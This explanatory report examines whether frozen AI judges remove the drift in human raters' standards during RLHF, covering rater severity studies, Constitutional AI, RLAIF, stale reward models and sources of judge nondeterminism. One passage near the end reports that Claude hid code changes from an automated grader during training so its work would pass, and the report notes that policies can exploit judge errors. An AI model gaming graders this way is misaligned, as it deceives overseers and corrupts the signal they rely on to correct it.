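# Frozen AI judges as raters: whether they remove drift, and the biases they bring

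## How do human raters' standards drift during training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for training language models on people's judgements of their answers. A training programme can run for months, during which the raters' standards can change as well as the model, so a score in month six may not mean what it meant in month one. One proposed remedy is to give some or all of the rating to a frozen judge, a second language model that scores or compares answers. Its weights, prompt, rubric (the written criteria) and decoding settings (the rules for turning its predictions into text) stay fixed.

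### The training loop

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes RLHF in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on curated prompts and responses. Raters then compare outputs for the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each prompt and response pair a single number. Finally, developers train the model, called the policy, to produce responses that earn higher numbers, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. They can then collect new ratings on the updated policy's outputs and repeat the process.

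Reward models are usually based on the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ as $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$. Here $r(y)$ is the reward for $y$, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference of zero into 50% and a large positive difference into near certainty. The formula is usually read as assuming that all the labels reflect one stable $r$ and that disagreement between raters is random variation around it. If raters' standards change between January and June, a reward model trained on labels from both months learns a mixture of the two standards.

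### What drift does to a score

Suppose a rater gives an answer 7 out of 10 in January and, without recognising it, gives it 5 in June, when the intended standard would put it at 6. Two scores are too few to explain the gap. If this rater's scores for the same answer usually vary by a couple of points from day to day, the gap is probably noise, which is random error that averages out over many ratings. If the June scores are about two points lower across hundreds of re-rated answers, the rater has drifted. Drift is a change over time in the score a rater would give to the same output. This rater's bias, or systematic difference from the intended standard, went from +1 to −1. Their severity, or general tendency to score low or high, rose. Resolution is the ability to give different scores to outputs of different quality. If a better answer got 9 in January and 7 in June, the rater still puts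 two points between the answers and has kept the same resolution. If both answers get a 5 in June, the rater has lost resolution too.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, write a score as $y = \theta + \gamma + \varepsilon$, where $\theta$ is the quality of the thing rated, $\gamma$ is the rater's severity term (negative for a harsh rater), and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Researchers who study exam marking have long used similar models, and *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* covers severity that changes over time. Collecting more ratings reduces $\varepsilon$ but not $\gamma$. If a policy's answers improve by one point while the raters become one point harsher, the average score stays the same.

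Zhang and Esposito found that a change in reviewers had hidden the improvement of an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video. Human reviewers at the firm using the agent scored 2,611 recordings against a rubric between March and August 2026, and the raw average barely rose, by 0.002 standard deviations a month. But a second reviewer had joined in May and scored the same batches of recordings 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. After adjusting for that gap, the agent improved by 0.102 standard deviations a month. Using only the scores of the first reviewer, who worked throughout the period, the improvement was 0.124 standard deviations a month.

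Severity changed in this case because the roster changed. A single reviewer who slowly grew harsher would shift the average in the same way, but without a new reviewer to make the cause apparent. Zhang and Esposito concede that a drift common to both reviewers would look just like a change in the agent; only rescoring saved outputs (an anchor set) could tell the two apart.

Raters can also become more lenient, so scores rise even though the work has not improved. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) cites an online labour market where the average rating rose from about 3.8 stars to about 4.1 in the first three months of a new rating system.

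The effect of drift on the policy depends on the kind of label. If raters become stricter or more lenient by the same amount toward both answers in a comparison, the shift cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between the answers' scores. The shift remains in absolute labels, such as scores out of ten or verdicts of "acceptable", so pooling those labels across months mixes different standards. A change in what raters like, such as a growing taste for short answers, affects both kinds of label.

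### The Duke two-wave study

The simplest way to look for drift is to have people rate the same thing twice. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) did this with 63 active researchers from six departments at Duke University. In each of two waves, a median of 23 days apart, every participant rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written control idea, drawn from a recent paper close to their field. The control was the same in both waves, and participants weren't told it would return. They scored each idea on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 10, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

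People did not repeat their own marks very consistently. Test–retest reliability for the overall mark was 0.586 (95% interval 0.348 to 0.759), where 1 means perfect repetition. The researchers calculated that one person's mark would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could confidently call it a real change of mind. The average mark for the control rose by 0.44 points, with an interval from −0.12 to 1.01.

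That interval includes zero, and any real movement is towards leniency. The study shows that participants' judgement was unstable, but not that their standards rose. When Zhang and colleagues modelled the overall mark from the eight criteria, they found no significant change in the weight participants gave to any of them. The control's position in the survey, the quality of the ideas before it, the time of day, the gap between waves and the participant's seniority did not explain the changes in judgement. Greater familiarity with the questionnaire may have played a part.

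The second half of the study shows how such instability affects a claim of progress. Between the waves, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to the first-wave ratings and let it choose each participant's six second-wave ideas from the same pool of 100 candidates. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one. Most studies would have reported this as a gain, but the control idea's score had also risen, even though its wording was the same. When the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the control from their change on the AI-selected ideas, the difference fell from 0.29 to −0.156.

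The two selections shared nearly three ideas out of six on average, which would dilute any real difference. Among ideas that appeared in only one wave, the raw gain was larger, at 0.57 points, but it shrank to a non-significant 0.12 after the same correction. The correction relies on a single control idea per person, though, and each of those ratings is as noisy as the reliability figure implies. The interval around −0.156 runs from −0.766 to 0.454, so a modest real improvement remains possible, but the raw gain of 0.29 cannot count as evidence for it.

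### Do raters grow stricter as outputs improve?

The most direct evidence that raters' standards rise comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024.

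Changes in who voted do not explain this rise. It was 1.90 points a month within the same voter (strictly, the same hashed network address), and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts and the length of the conversation lowered the main figure only to 1.57. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won as often at the end as at the start. Voters' severity therefore rose, while their ability to tell the better model from the worse one held steady.

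Across the site as a whole, the share of "both are bad" votes also stayed nearly flat while the models improved. It was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a model drawn from the August 2024 contests would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023.

It is less certain that better answers *caused* the harsher votes. Because the site, not the voter, chooses which models appear, Chen and colleagues could check whether seeing a strong model made a voter's next verdict harsher, and they found that it did not. Any effect of exposure must therefore build up slowly or come from AI that people use elsewhere. The average quality of the models also rose almost linearly over time, so the data cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months. The questions may also have become harder in ways that can't be checked, since the log contains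 no prompt text, but the change would have to be large to explain the harsher votes.

Experiments fill part of that gap. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started from a listening test in which people had rated 187 speech systems on a five-point scale. They then played new listeners only the top eleven systems. None of the eleven had received a 1 in the original test, but many of their samples did in the new one, and the weakest system's score fell by 1.28 points. Cooper and Yamagishi also cite a rerun of a 2013 speech contest in which three old systems scored a full point lower when rated alongside four modern ones, though the old systems kept the same order.

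Le Maguer, King and Harte concluded from their own experiments on that contest, summarised in ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, that such scores behave as relative ones. For the same reason, *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) advises never comparing them across separate tests. All this is good causal evidence that a sample's score depends on what else is in the test. But Cooper and Yamagishi used different listeners for each test, so they did not observe any one person's standard changing.

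In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) studied a setting closer to the training loop. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest permitted route, rating every step from −50 to 50. The researchers scripted the dog to take the same mediocre route in the third round for every group, and varied only its behaviour in the first two rounds. People rated the identical first step of the third round +9.8 on average if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been mediocre and −10.8 if it had been good. So people were rating the step against what the dog had done before, but a good history made raters no harsher than a mediocre one.

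Reading outputs can also change the criteria people use to grade them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports this "criteria drift" among developers who were grading a model's outputs.

Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports little drift among exam raters. They stayed fairly stable in mathematics, became slightly more severe on short English answers, and moved in both directions on essays. The cumulative effect was less than one point on scales of more than 400 points. People who score against written criteria therefore don't always drift far, though pupils' essays presumably don't improve nearly as fast as language models do.

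Paid raters in a training programme probably raise their standards over time, but nobody knows by how much, because the evidence comes from other kinds of raters. Arena's voters are volunteers with no rubric, and the people who trained the dog had a few minutes' practice. Chen and colleagues suggest settling the question with an experiment that exposes people to stronger or weaker AI, then has them all rate the same saved pairs of answers.

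### Fatigue, distress and other rater states

Raters also change for reasons unrelated to the outputs. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of people who each labelled 200 images in a row. One of them was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got sharply worse. The researchers picked that annotator as an extreme case, and the whole group averaged 94.9% accuracy. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators gave longer and longer runs of identical labels as the batches went by, though the trend was clear in only two of them. The runs peaked in the batches where agreement fell fastest, as one would expect if the annotators were paying less attention.

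Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that distressed raters might favour answers that offer immediate comfort. Content moderators often work under sustained psychological strain, and the same vendors may employ people to compare model outputs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk include a plan for testing the hypothesis and acknowledge that direct evidence from preference raters is scarce.

The same arithmetic applies to any state that raters share, including tiredness. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters in an altered state, and that state shifts the probability of preferring one answer by $\delta$, the average preference shifts by $f\delta$ however many labels the developers collect. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a preference of 50% becomes 53%. A reward model that fits this preference exactly widens the reward gap between the two answers by about 0.12. An ideally optimised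 policy then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $\exp(0.12/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a three-point shift in the labels therefore multiplies those odds by about 3.3. The inputs are illustrative; nobody has measured them in a real programme.

Some evidence suggests that inconsistency skews real preference data in a particular direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent annotators from RLHF data and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If those annotators had only added evenly spread noise, removing them should have flipped fewer verdicts.

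### The case for a fixed judge

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Both are meant to keep human raters consistent, whereas a frozen judge would replace some or all of them. Fatigue does not affect its scores after 120 items. It does not learn from the outputs it scores, and it cannot compare today's answers with last month's unless someone puts those in its prompt. Its severity term $\gamma$ for a given output should therefore be the same in month one and month six, whether developers use the judge only to track progress or also to supply the training labels, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It can also score January's saved answers and June's new ones on the same afternoon, under the same instructions. Human raters can reread the January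 answers in June too, but they will judge them by their June standards.

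## How does AI feedback replace human ratings?

Developers can use an AI judge at different points in training. In Constitutional AI, a model compares answers for harmlessness, while people still compare them for helpfulness. In canonical RLAIF, a judge makes all the comparisons. Both designs use the comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores the policy's outputs. Direct RLAIF has no reward model, so the judge scores every output during training.

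### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without asking anyone to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles to replace those labels.

Before any rating took place, the researchers trained a model to give better answers. They gave prompts designed to draw out harmful answers to an assistant trained only to be helpful. They then told the assistant to criticise its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. They did this four times for each prompt, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites.

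The fine-tuned model then produced two answers to each of 182,831 such prompts, and a separate "feedback model" acted as judge. Its prompt contained the conversation, one principle, and the two answers as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers read off the log-probabilities $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ that the judge assigned to the two options, and turned them into a preference with a softmax:

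$$p_A = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B}}$$

If the judge gives option A a probability of 30% and option B 10%, with the rest spread over other words, then $p_A$ is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Bai and colleagues used 0.75 as a "soft" label, which worked much better than rounding it up to 1. They mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture, and used it as the reward for reinforcement learning.

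The feedback model and the list of principles stay fixed during labelling, and the reward model stays fixed once reinforcement learning begins. The principle used for each pair is drawn from the same list of 16, so a pair could get a different label on a second pass, but this variation is noise rather than drift. The helpfulness labels could still drift if a developer collected new ones every month and the human raters' standards changed.

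The same work includes an example of a human standard changing. In Anthropic's earlier research, crowdworkers picked the more harmless answer, and they often rewarded evasions such as "I can't answer that". For the 2022 tests, the researchers told workers to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. They also switched from the platforms Upwork and MTurk to the vendor Surge AI. Bai and colleagues suspect that the new instructions narrowed the measured harmlessness gap between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers can make a similar change with an AI judge by editing a principle and rerunning the labelling. They then know exactly when the standard changed and can relabel the old data to match.

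The change also makes the main result harder to interpret. Crowdworkers found the policy trained on AI labels more harmless than the one trained on human harmlessness labels. But those human labels came from the earlier period, so crowdworkers judged the human-trained policy by a different standard from the one it was trained on.

### Canonical RLAIF

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) replaced all the human labels with labels from an AI judge and compared the result directly with ordinary RLHF on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The judge was Google's PaLM 2 Large, and both the policy and the reward model started from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

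The judge's prompt opened with instructions and ended with two answers to compare. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the judge first wrote out some reasoning, which the researchers appended to the prompt. They then took a softmax over the tokens "1" and "2", as Bai and colleagues had done with A and B. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the two, because their judges, especially the smallest, tended to favour an answer based on its position.

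The next step was to train the reward model. With a human label, which names a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ for prompt $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, and the loss falls as the reward model puts the winner further ahead. A soft label gives the first answer a probability $p$. Writing $\Delta$ for $r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$, the loss becomes

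$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

For a single pair, this is smallest when $\Delta = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. A label of 0.6 gives a reward gap of about 0.4, and a label of 0.99 gives a gap of about 4.6. This difference explains a problem that Bai and colleagues had when their judge reasoned before answering. The reasoning usually settled on one answer, so the judge's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. They got better behaviour by clamping these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the gap to about 0.4.

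Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model's raw score has no fixed meaning as a grade, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Developers who want to track absolute progress need another measure.

In canonical RLAIF, the judge's weights, prompt and decoding settings stay fixed while it labels the data. The judge is not used after that, and the reward model trained on its labels stays fixed while the policy trains. Keeping a judge fixed for longer takes some care. Lee and colleagues warn that Google may change the PaLM 2 models it offers through its cloud service, so anyone repeating the work might not get the same labels.

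### Stale reward models

Even with a frozen judge, the reward can become less trustworthy during training. Developers usually train the reward model on outputs from the starting policy. As the policy changes, its outputs look less like those examples, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale".

Suppose the judge gives accurate summaries higher ratings, and the longer summaries in the original data happened to be more accurate. A reward model could learn to reward length. The policy would then write longer and longer summaries, padded with mistakes, and the reward would keep rising. The judge would give those summaries low ratings, but it no longer rates new summaries.

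Staleness is different from drift. A stale reward model gives the same output the same number in month one and month six. What has changed is the kind of output it has to score. Put the reward model's score $r$, the judge's score $J$ and the intended score $q$ on a common scale, and the total error splits in two:

$$r - q = (r - J) + (J - q)$$

The first bracketed term is the gap between the reward model and the judge, which tends to grow as the policy moves away from the old outputs. The second is the judge's own error.

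Retraining the reward model periodically on fresh outputs can shrink the first bracketed term, but Lee and colleagues describe this as time-consuming. A frozen judge has an advantage over human raters here because it labels the new batch under the same instructions as the old one. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy also helps by discouraging outputs on which the reward model is unreliable, but it limits how much the policy can learn.

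### Direct RLAIF

Direct RLAIF gets rid of the first bracket altogether. The judge's prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10 for a single answer, where 1 means awful and 10 means perfect. Instead of taking the most likely score, Lee and colleagues compute the probability of each one, normalise so that the ten add up to 1, and take the weighted sum:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

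If the judge puts 20% probability on a score of 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8, the answer gets the weighted average, 7.1. For a slightly better answer, the judge might move 5% from 7 to 8, which raises the average to 7.15 even though the most likely score is still 7. The researchers rescale this score to run from −1 to 1 and use it as the reward.

This setup has no reward model to go stale. The judge rates the policy's latest outputs directly, however much they differ from the early ones. Only the policy changes during training, while the judge's weights and prompt stay fixed.

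The second bracket, $J - q$, remains. A constant error is harmless, because if the judge marks every answer one point too low, every policy loses one point and the ranking of policies stays the same. The damage comes from errors that differ between answers, such as overrating confident wording or missing a subtle mistake. The judge can also misjudge unfamiliar outputs, since it too learned from a finite set of texts. Direct scoring removes the errors made in copying the judge, but the policy can still exploit the judge's own errors.

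A direct judge takes more computing power, however, because it has to score every answer that the policy generates during training. A canonical judge labels a dataset only once, so developers can use a large model as the judge. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as their direct judge to save computing power, although it had matched human preferences on pairs of summaries only 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large.

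### Lee and colleagues' results

These experiments were first released in 2023 and the models are now outdated, but the results remain a useful side-by-side comparison. Human evaluators ranked or graded about 6,000 responses, with three people on each. For the first two tasks, the table shows how often evaluators preferred the trained policy to the baseline, a model with only supervised fine-tuning. For harmless dialogue, it shows the share of responses that evaluators called harmless, which was 64% for the baseline. The last two columns show how often each reward model matched human preferences that were not in its training data.

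| Task | Policy, AI labels | Policy, human labels | Reward model, AI labels | Reward model, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 71% | 73% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | 88% | 76% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

The small differences on summaries and helpful dialogue are not statistically significant, and in direct comparisons evaluators chose the AI-trained policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. The difference on harmlessness is significant. Both kinds of training made answers longer, which people tend to like. Correcting for length lowered the two methods' summarisation win rates against the baseline to 59% and 61%, which still leaves them about even.

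On every task, reward models trained on AI labels matched human preferences less often than those trained on human labels, yet they produced policies that people liked just as much or more. Part of the explanation is that the human-trained models had an advantage on the test, because their training labels came from the same source as the test labels. Agreement with human preferences was also a poor predictor of policy quality. On summaries, a simple prompt for the judge led to a reward model that matched human preferences 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a detailed prompt with reasoning. But evaluators preferred the policy from the detailed prompt in 59% of comparisons.

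The judge can be the same size as the policy. When PaLM 2 Extra-Small labelled summaries for a policy of its own size, evaluators preferred the result to the baseline 68% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the researchers used the same checkpoint as both the direct judge and the starting policy. The judge stayed frozen while the policy trained, and evaluators preferred the trained version 66% of the time. So a frozen judge can improve a policy that starts out identical to it, at least for a while.

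Direct scoring also did better than training a reward model on labels from a judge of the same size. On summaries, it beat the baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the reward model, and it won 60% of head-to-head comparisons between the two, or 56% after correcting for length. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to avoiding staleness, but the experiment can't show how much that contributed. The reward model had learned from public datasets of other models' outputs, so its examples were a poor match from the first step. The judge also compared pairs of answers when labeling data for the reward model, but graded single answers in direct scoring.

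The researchers estimated that an AI label costs about 6 cents and a human label about 67 cents. They also found that training a reward model on human and AI labels together brought no improvement over human labels alone.

The study supports the claim that AI labels can train a policy about as well as human labels over a single run, and a frozen judge would not be worth considering if they couldn't. The study did not test drift, because the human labels came from existing datasets and the evaluators who judged the finished policies did not return months later to judge new ones.

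### Is human feedback noisy and AI feedback biased?

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces these methods. The publisher Manning's overview of the chapter *Synthetic Data* gives the rule of thumb that AI preference data is less noisy than human preference data but more biased.

If the rule is right, it matters a good deal, because collecting more ratings reduces noise but not bias. The average of $n$ independent ratings with bias $b$ and noise variance $v$ has an expected squared error of $b^2 + v/n$. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, people have a bias of 0.2 and a noise of 2 points (a variance of 4), while a judge has a bias of 0.5 and a noise of 0.5. With one rating each, the squared error is about 4.0 for people and 0.5 for the judge. With a hundred each, it is 0.08 for people and 0.25 for the judge. People become more accurate than the judge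 at about 18 ratings each. If AI ratings were ten times cheaper, so that the judge could give ten for every human rating, that point would move only to about 19, because the judge's noise was already small. These inputs are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the rule does.

Whether human labels have "low bias" depends on what counts as the right answer. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any gap between the AI's probability of preferring an answer and the human probability. That definition makes human labels unbiased automatically, but they can still be biased relative to an intended standard. Anthropic wanted an assistant that explained its refusals, but its crowdworkers had taught it to evade. Lee and colleagues used harmlessness labels from the same Anthropic project, and other human evaluators judged the policy trained on those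 labels worse than the AI-trained one. Noisier labels could also explain that result, but the evasiveness was a bias, and collecting more labels under the old instructions would have reinforced it. Human bias can also change over time, as it did among Chatbot Arena voters, who grew harsher every month towards the same pairs of models.

The "low noise" half of the claim is better supported. A judge with fixed settings and no random sampling should give the same label every time for the same prompt. But its labels can still depend on things that shouldn't matter. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed summarisation prompt lowered PaLM 2 Large's agreement with people from 77.4% to 69.8%. Randomly sampling its reasoning 16 times and averaging the results lowered agreement from 78.0% to as low as 72.8%. Whether a flaw adds noise or bias can also depend on the set-up. A judge that favours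 the first answer adds noise if developers shuffle the order, and bias if the new policy's answer always comes first.

AI labels are more repeatable than human labels, but they are probably also more biased relative to what people currently prefer. The rule treats human bias as small and constant, so it is least reliable for a programme that runs for months.

### What laboratories do now

The hybrid that Bai and colleagues built is still recognisable in Anthropic's recent reports. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists reinforcement learning from both human feedback and AI feedback among the training methods. It also says that crowdworkers help through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from later that year, repeats the passage on crowdworkers, but its account of training names no reinforcement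 learning method. It instead describes the goal of training an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the constitution's list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind the values. Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, which the feedback model produced in 2022. Some of the other data needs no judge because the model learns from it by predicting the text. For example, on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes training a base model on AI-written documents, including fictional stories and accounts of who Claude is.

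Current training also uses automated grading. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that during some exercises, Claude hid code changes from the automated system grading its work so that the work would pass. The grader could have been a set of software tests or another model, and a policy under training can learn to get past either.

OpenAI has its own written principles, the Model Spec. OpenAI says they include a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply and a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue. This commitment specifies what training should reward, but not how much of the rating people do.

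Rubrics have made direct scoring possible in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically. As Manning describes it, a judge scores each response against criteria written for that prompt, some of them strict rules and others matters of degree, and the scores serve as the reward. Developers use this for scientific reasoning and factual accuracy, among other things. Freezing such a judge means storing the criteria for every prompt, since a model that rewrites them each time could shift the standard even if its weights stay the same. Manning's overview also describes a common division of labour in which AI judges do most of the routine labelling and people take the hard or sensitive cases. People also set the objectives and build the benchmarks.

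It is hard to find out whether any laboratory keeps a judge frozen for long. Anthropic's announcement does not specify which version of Claude ranks the responses. According to the announcement, the constitution will keep changing, and the data can help train future versions of Claude. If each version ranks answers for the next, the judge and its rubric both change with every generation, even if they stay fixed within a single training run.

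## Does freezing a judge remove drift?

A judge can still drift after its developers fix its weights, prompt, rubric and decoding settings, because its scores also depend on the software and hardware that run it. If either changes, the same answer can get a different score in June than it got in January.

The judge's length limit and the code that reads its verdict are easy to overlook, but they have to stay fixed too. In a pilot experiment for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), no verdict could be extracted from about 24% of one judge's replies because the judge reached its length limit before giving one. Forcing the replies into a set format solved the problem, but making the same repair in the middle of a training programme would change which answers get a score.

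### The noise that remains

Temperature affects repeatability more than any other decoding setting. It controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks others, so the same judge can give the same answer different scores because of random noise rather than drift.

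In one test from *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored each of 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the repeated scores rose from 0.07 at a temperature of zero to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The judge's average scores ranked the answers about equally well at all three temperatures.

Comparisons also vary between runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict. The rate was close to zero for about half the questions and reached 56% on one. Yagubyan had chosen closely matched answers, which makes this a hard test. Yagubyan also shuffled their order between trials, so some of the changes may come from the order rather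 than chance. At a temperature of zero, the average fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

Ayyagari ran a larger test at zero, with four judges hosted on Google's cloud platform. Each judge compared ten models' answers with a fixed baseline answer, and repeated every comparison ten times. On the 500 prompts of a benchmark called Arena-Hard, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on only 0.13% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with itself on 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5.2%, rising to 9.7% on a second benchmark. (These rates aren't directly comparable with Yagubyan's. If one verdict in ten differs from the majority, two random runs disagree 18% of the time.)

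Most of this noise averaged out over hundreds of prompts. No model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it, and Gemini put the same models in its top five every time. The rankings of closely matched models were less stable. Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

Not all newer judges are steadier. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), AI judges scored the same Thai bar-exam answers three times at a temperature of zero. Agreement between the three scorings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

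Developers can separate drift from noise by scoring a large set of saved answers more than once. In Yagubyan's data, a single score out of ten typically varied by about 0.6 points from one trial to the next at a temperature of 1. If the noise is independent between answers, the average over 400 answers would typically differ between two runs by only $0.6\sqrt{2/400}$, or about 0.04 points. A move of 0.2 points between January and June would therefore be drift, but noise could explain a move of 0.03. For a single verdict, developers need to repeat the trial instead. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time.

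### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical scores

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of $10^{20}$. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

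A language model performs many such sums for every token. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up each sum. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy and when it is quiet. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse which one ranks first, and everything the judge writes afterwards builds on that token. A judge that reasons before scoring writes many tokens, so its output has many chances to diverge in this way.

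Engineers can prevent this by writing the low-level routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, although the routines usually run slower as a result. Even then, the results are only certain to match on the same hardware and software versions.

Variation caused by server load is mostly noise, since load rises and falls, but a permanent hardware change can cause drift. If a provider moves a judge to new chips in April and the new arithmetic raises borderline scores, the judge's scores will be higher on average from then on, even though its weights and prompt haven't changed. Nobody has shown that this effect is large. Ayyagari measured how often verdicts changed but did not isolate the cause.

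### Downloaded and hosted judges

Developers who download a model's weights can keep them indefinitely and confirm that they haven't changed by checking a hash, a short code calculated from the file. They can also store the serving software and choose when to replace the hardware. With a hosted model, the provider controls all of this. The model name a developer requests may point to whichever version is newest. A dated snapshot is safer, but Zhang and Yang (2026) warn in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* that a provider can still change how it serves a snapshot without telling anyone. They also found that OpenAI's interface rejected their temperature setting for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so they had to use the provider's defaults.

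Providers can also withdraw hosted models. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one became unavailable on the platform during the study. Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) was using Claude Sonnet 4 to score essays when the provider classed it as a legacy model and closed it to accounts like Sunkavalli's. The judge had finished the Portuguese essays but never scored the English ones. A training programme that loses its judge this way has to switch to another, and it can link the new judge's scale to the old one only through outputs that the old judge has already scored.

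### Three ways a new version can differ

Zhang and Yang describe a judge as a function that turns an output into a score:

$$s = g(w \cdot z + b)$$

Here $z$ lists an assessment of the output on each criterion, such as soundness, evidence or novelty. The weights $w$ set how much each criterion counts, and the offset $b$ raises or lowers every total. The function $g$ converts the total into a mark on the scale, with higher totals getting higher marks.

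Suppose one research proposal scores 8 for evidence and 4 for novelty, and another scores 5 and 8. A judge that weights evidence at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3 gives them totals of 6.8 and 5.9. If a new version of the judge scores every proposal one point lower, the totals become 5.8 and 4.9. Zhang and Yang call this a moved origin, which is the same as a change in severity. Developers can correct it by adding the point back.

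If the new version swaps the two weights, the totals become 5.2 and 7.1, and the other proposal wins. When the order changes, no formula can convert old scores into new ones, because two proposals with the same old score may now receive different ones. Developers have to rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge. If $g$ becomes so flat that nearly every total comes out as a 7, the judge has lost resolution, and correcting its scores can recover very little of the difference between proposals.

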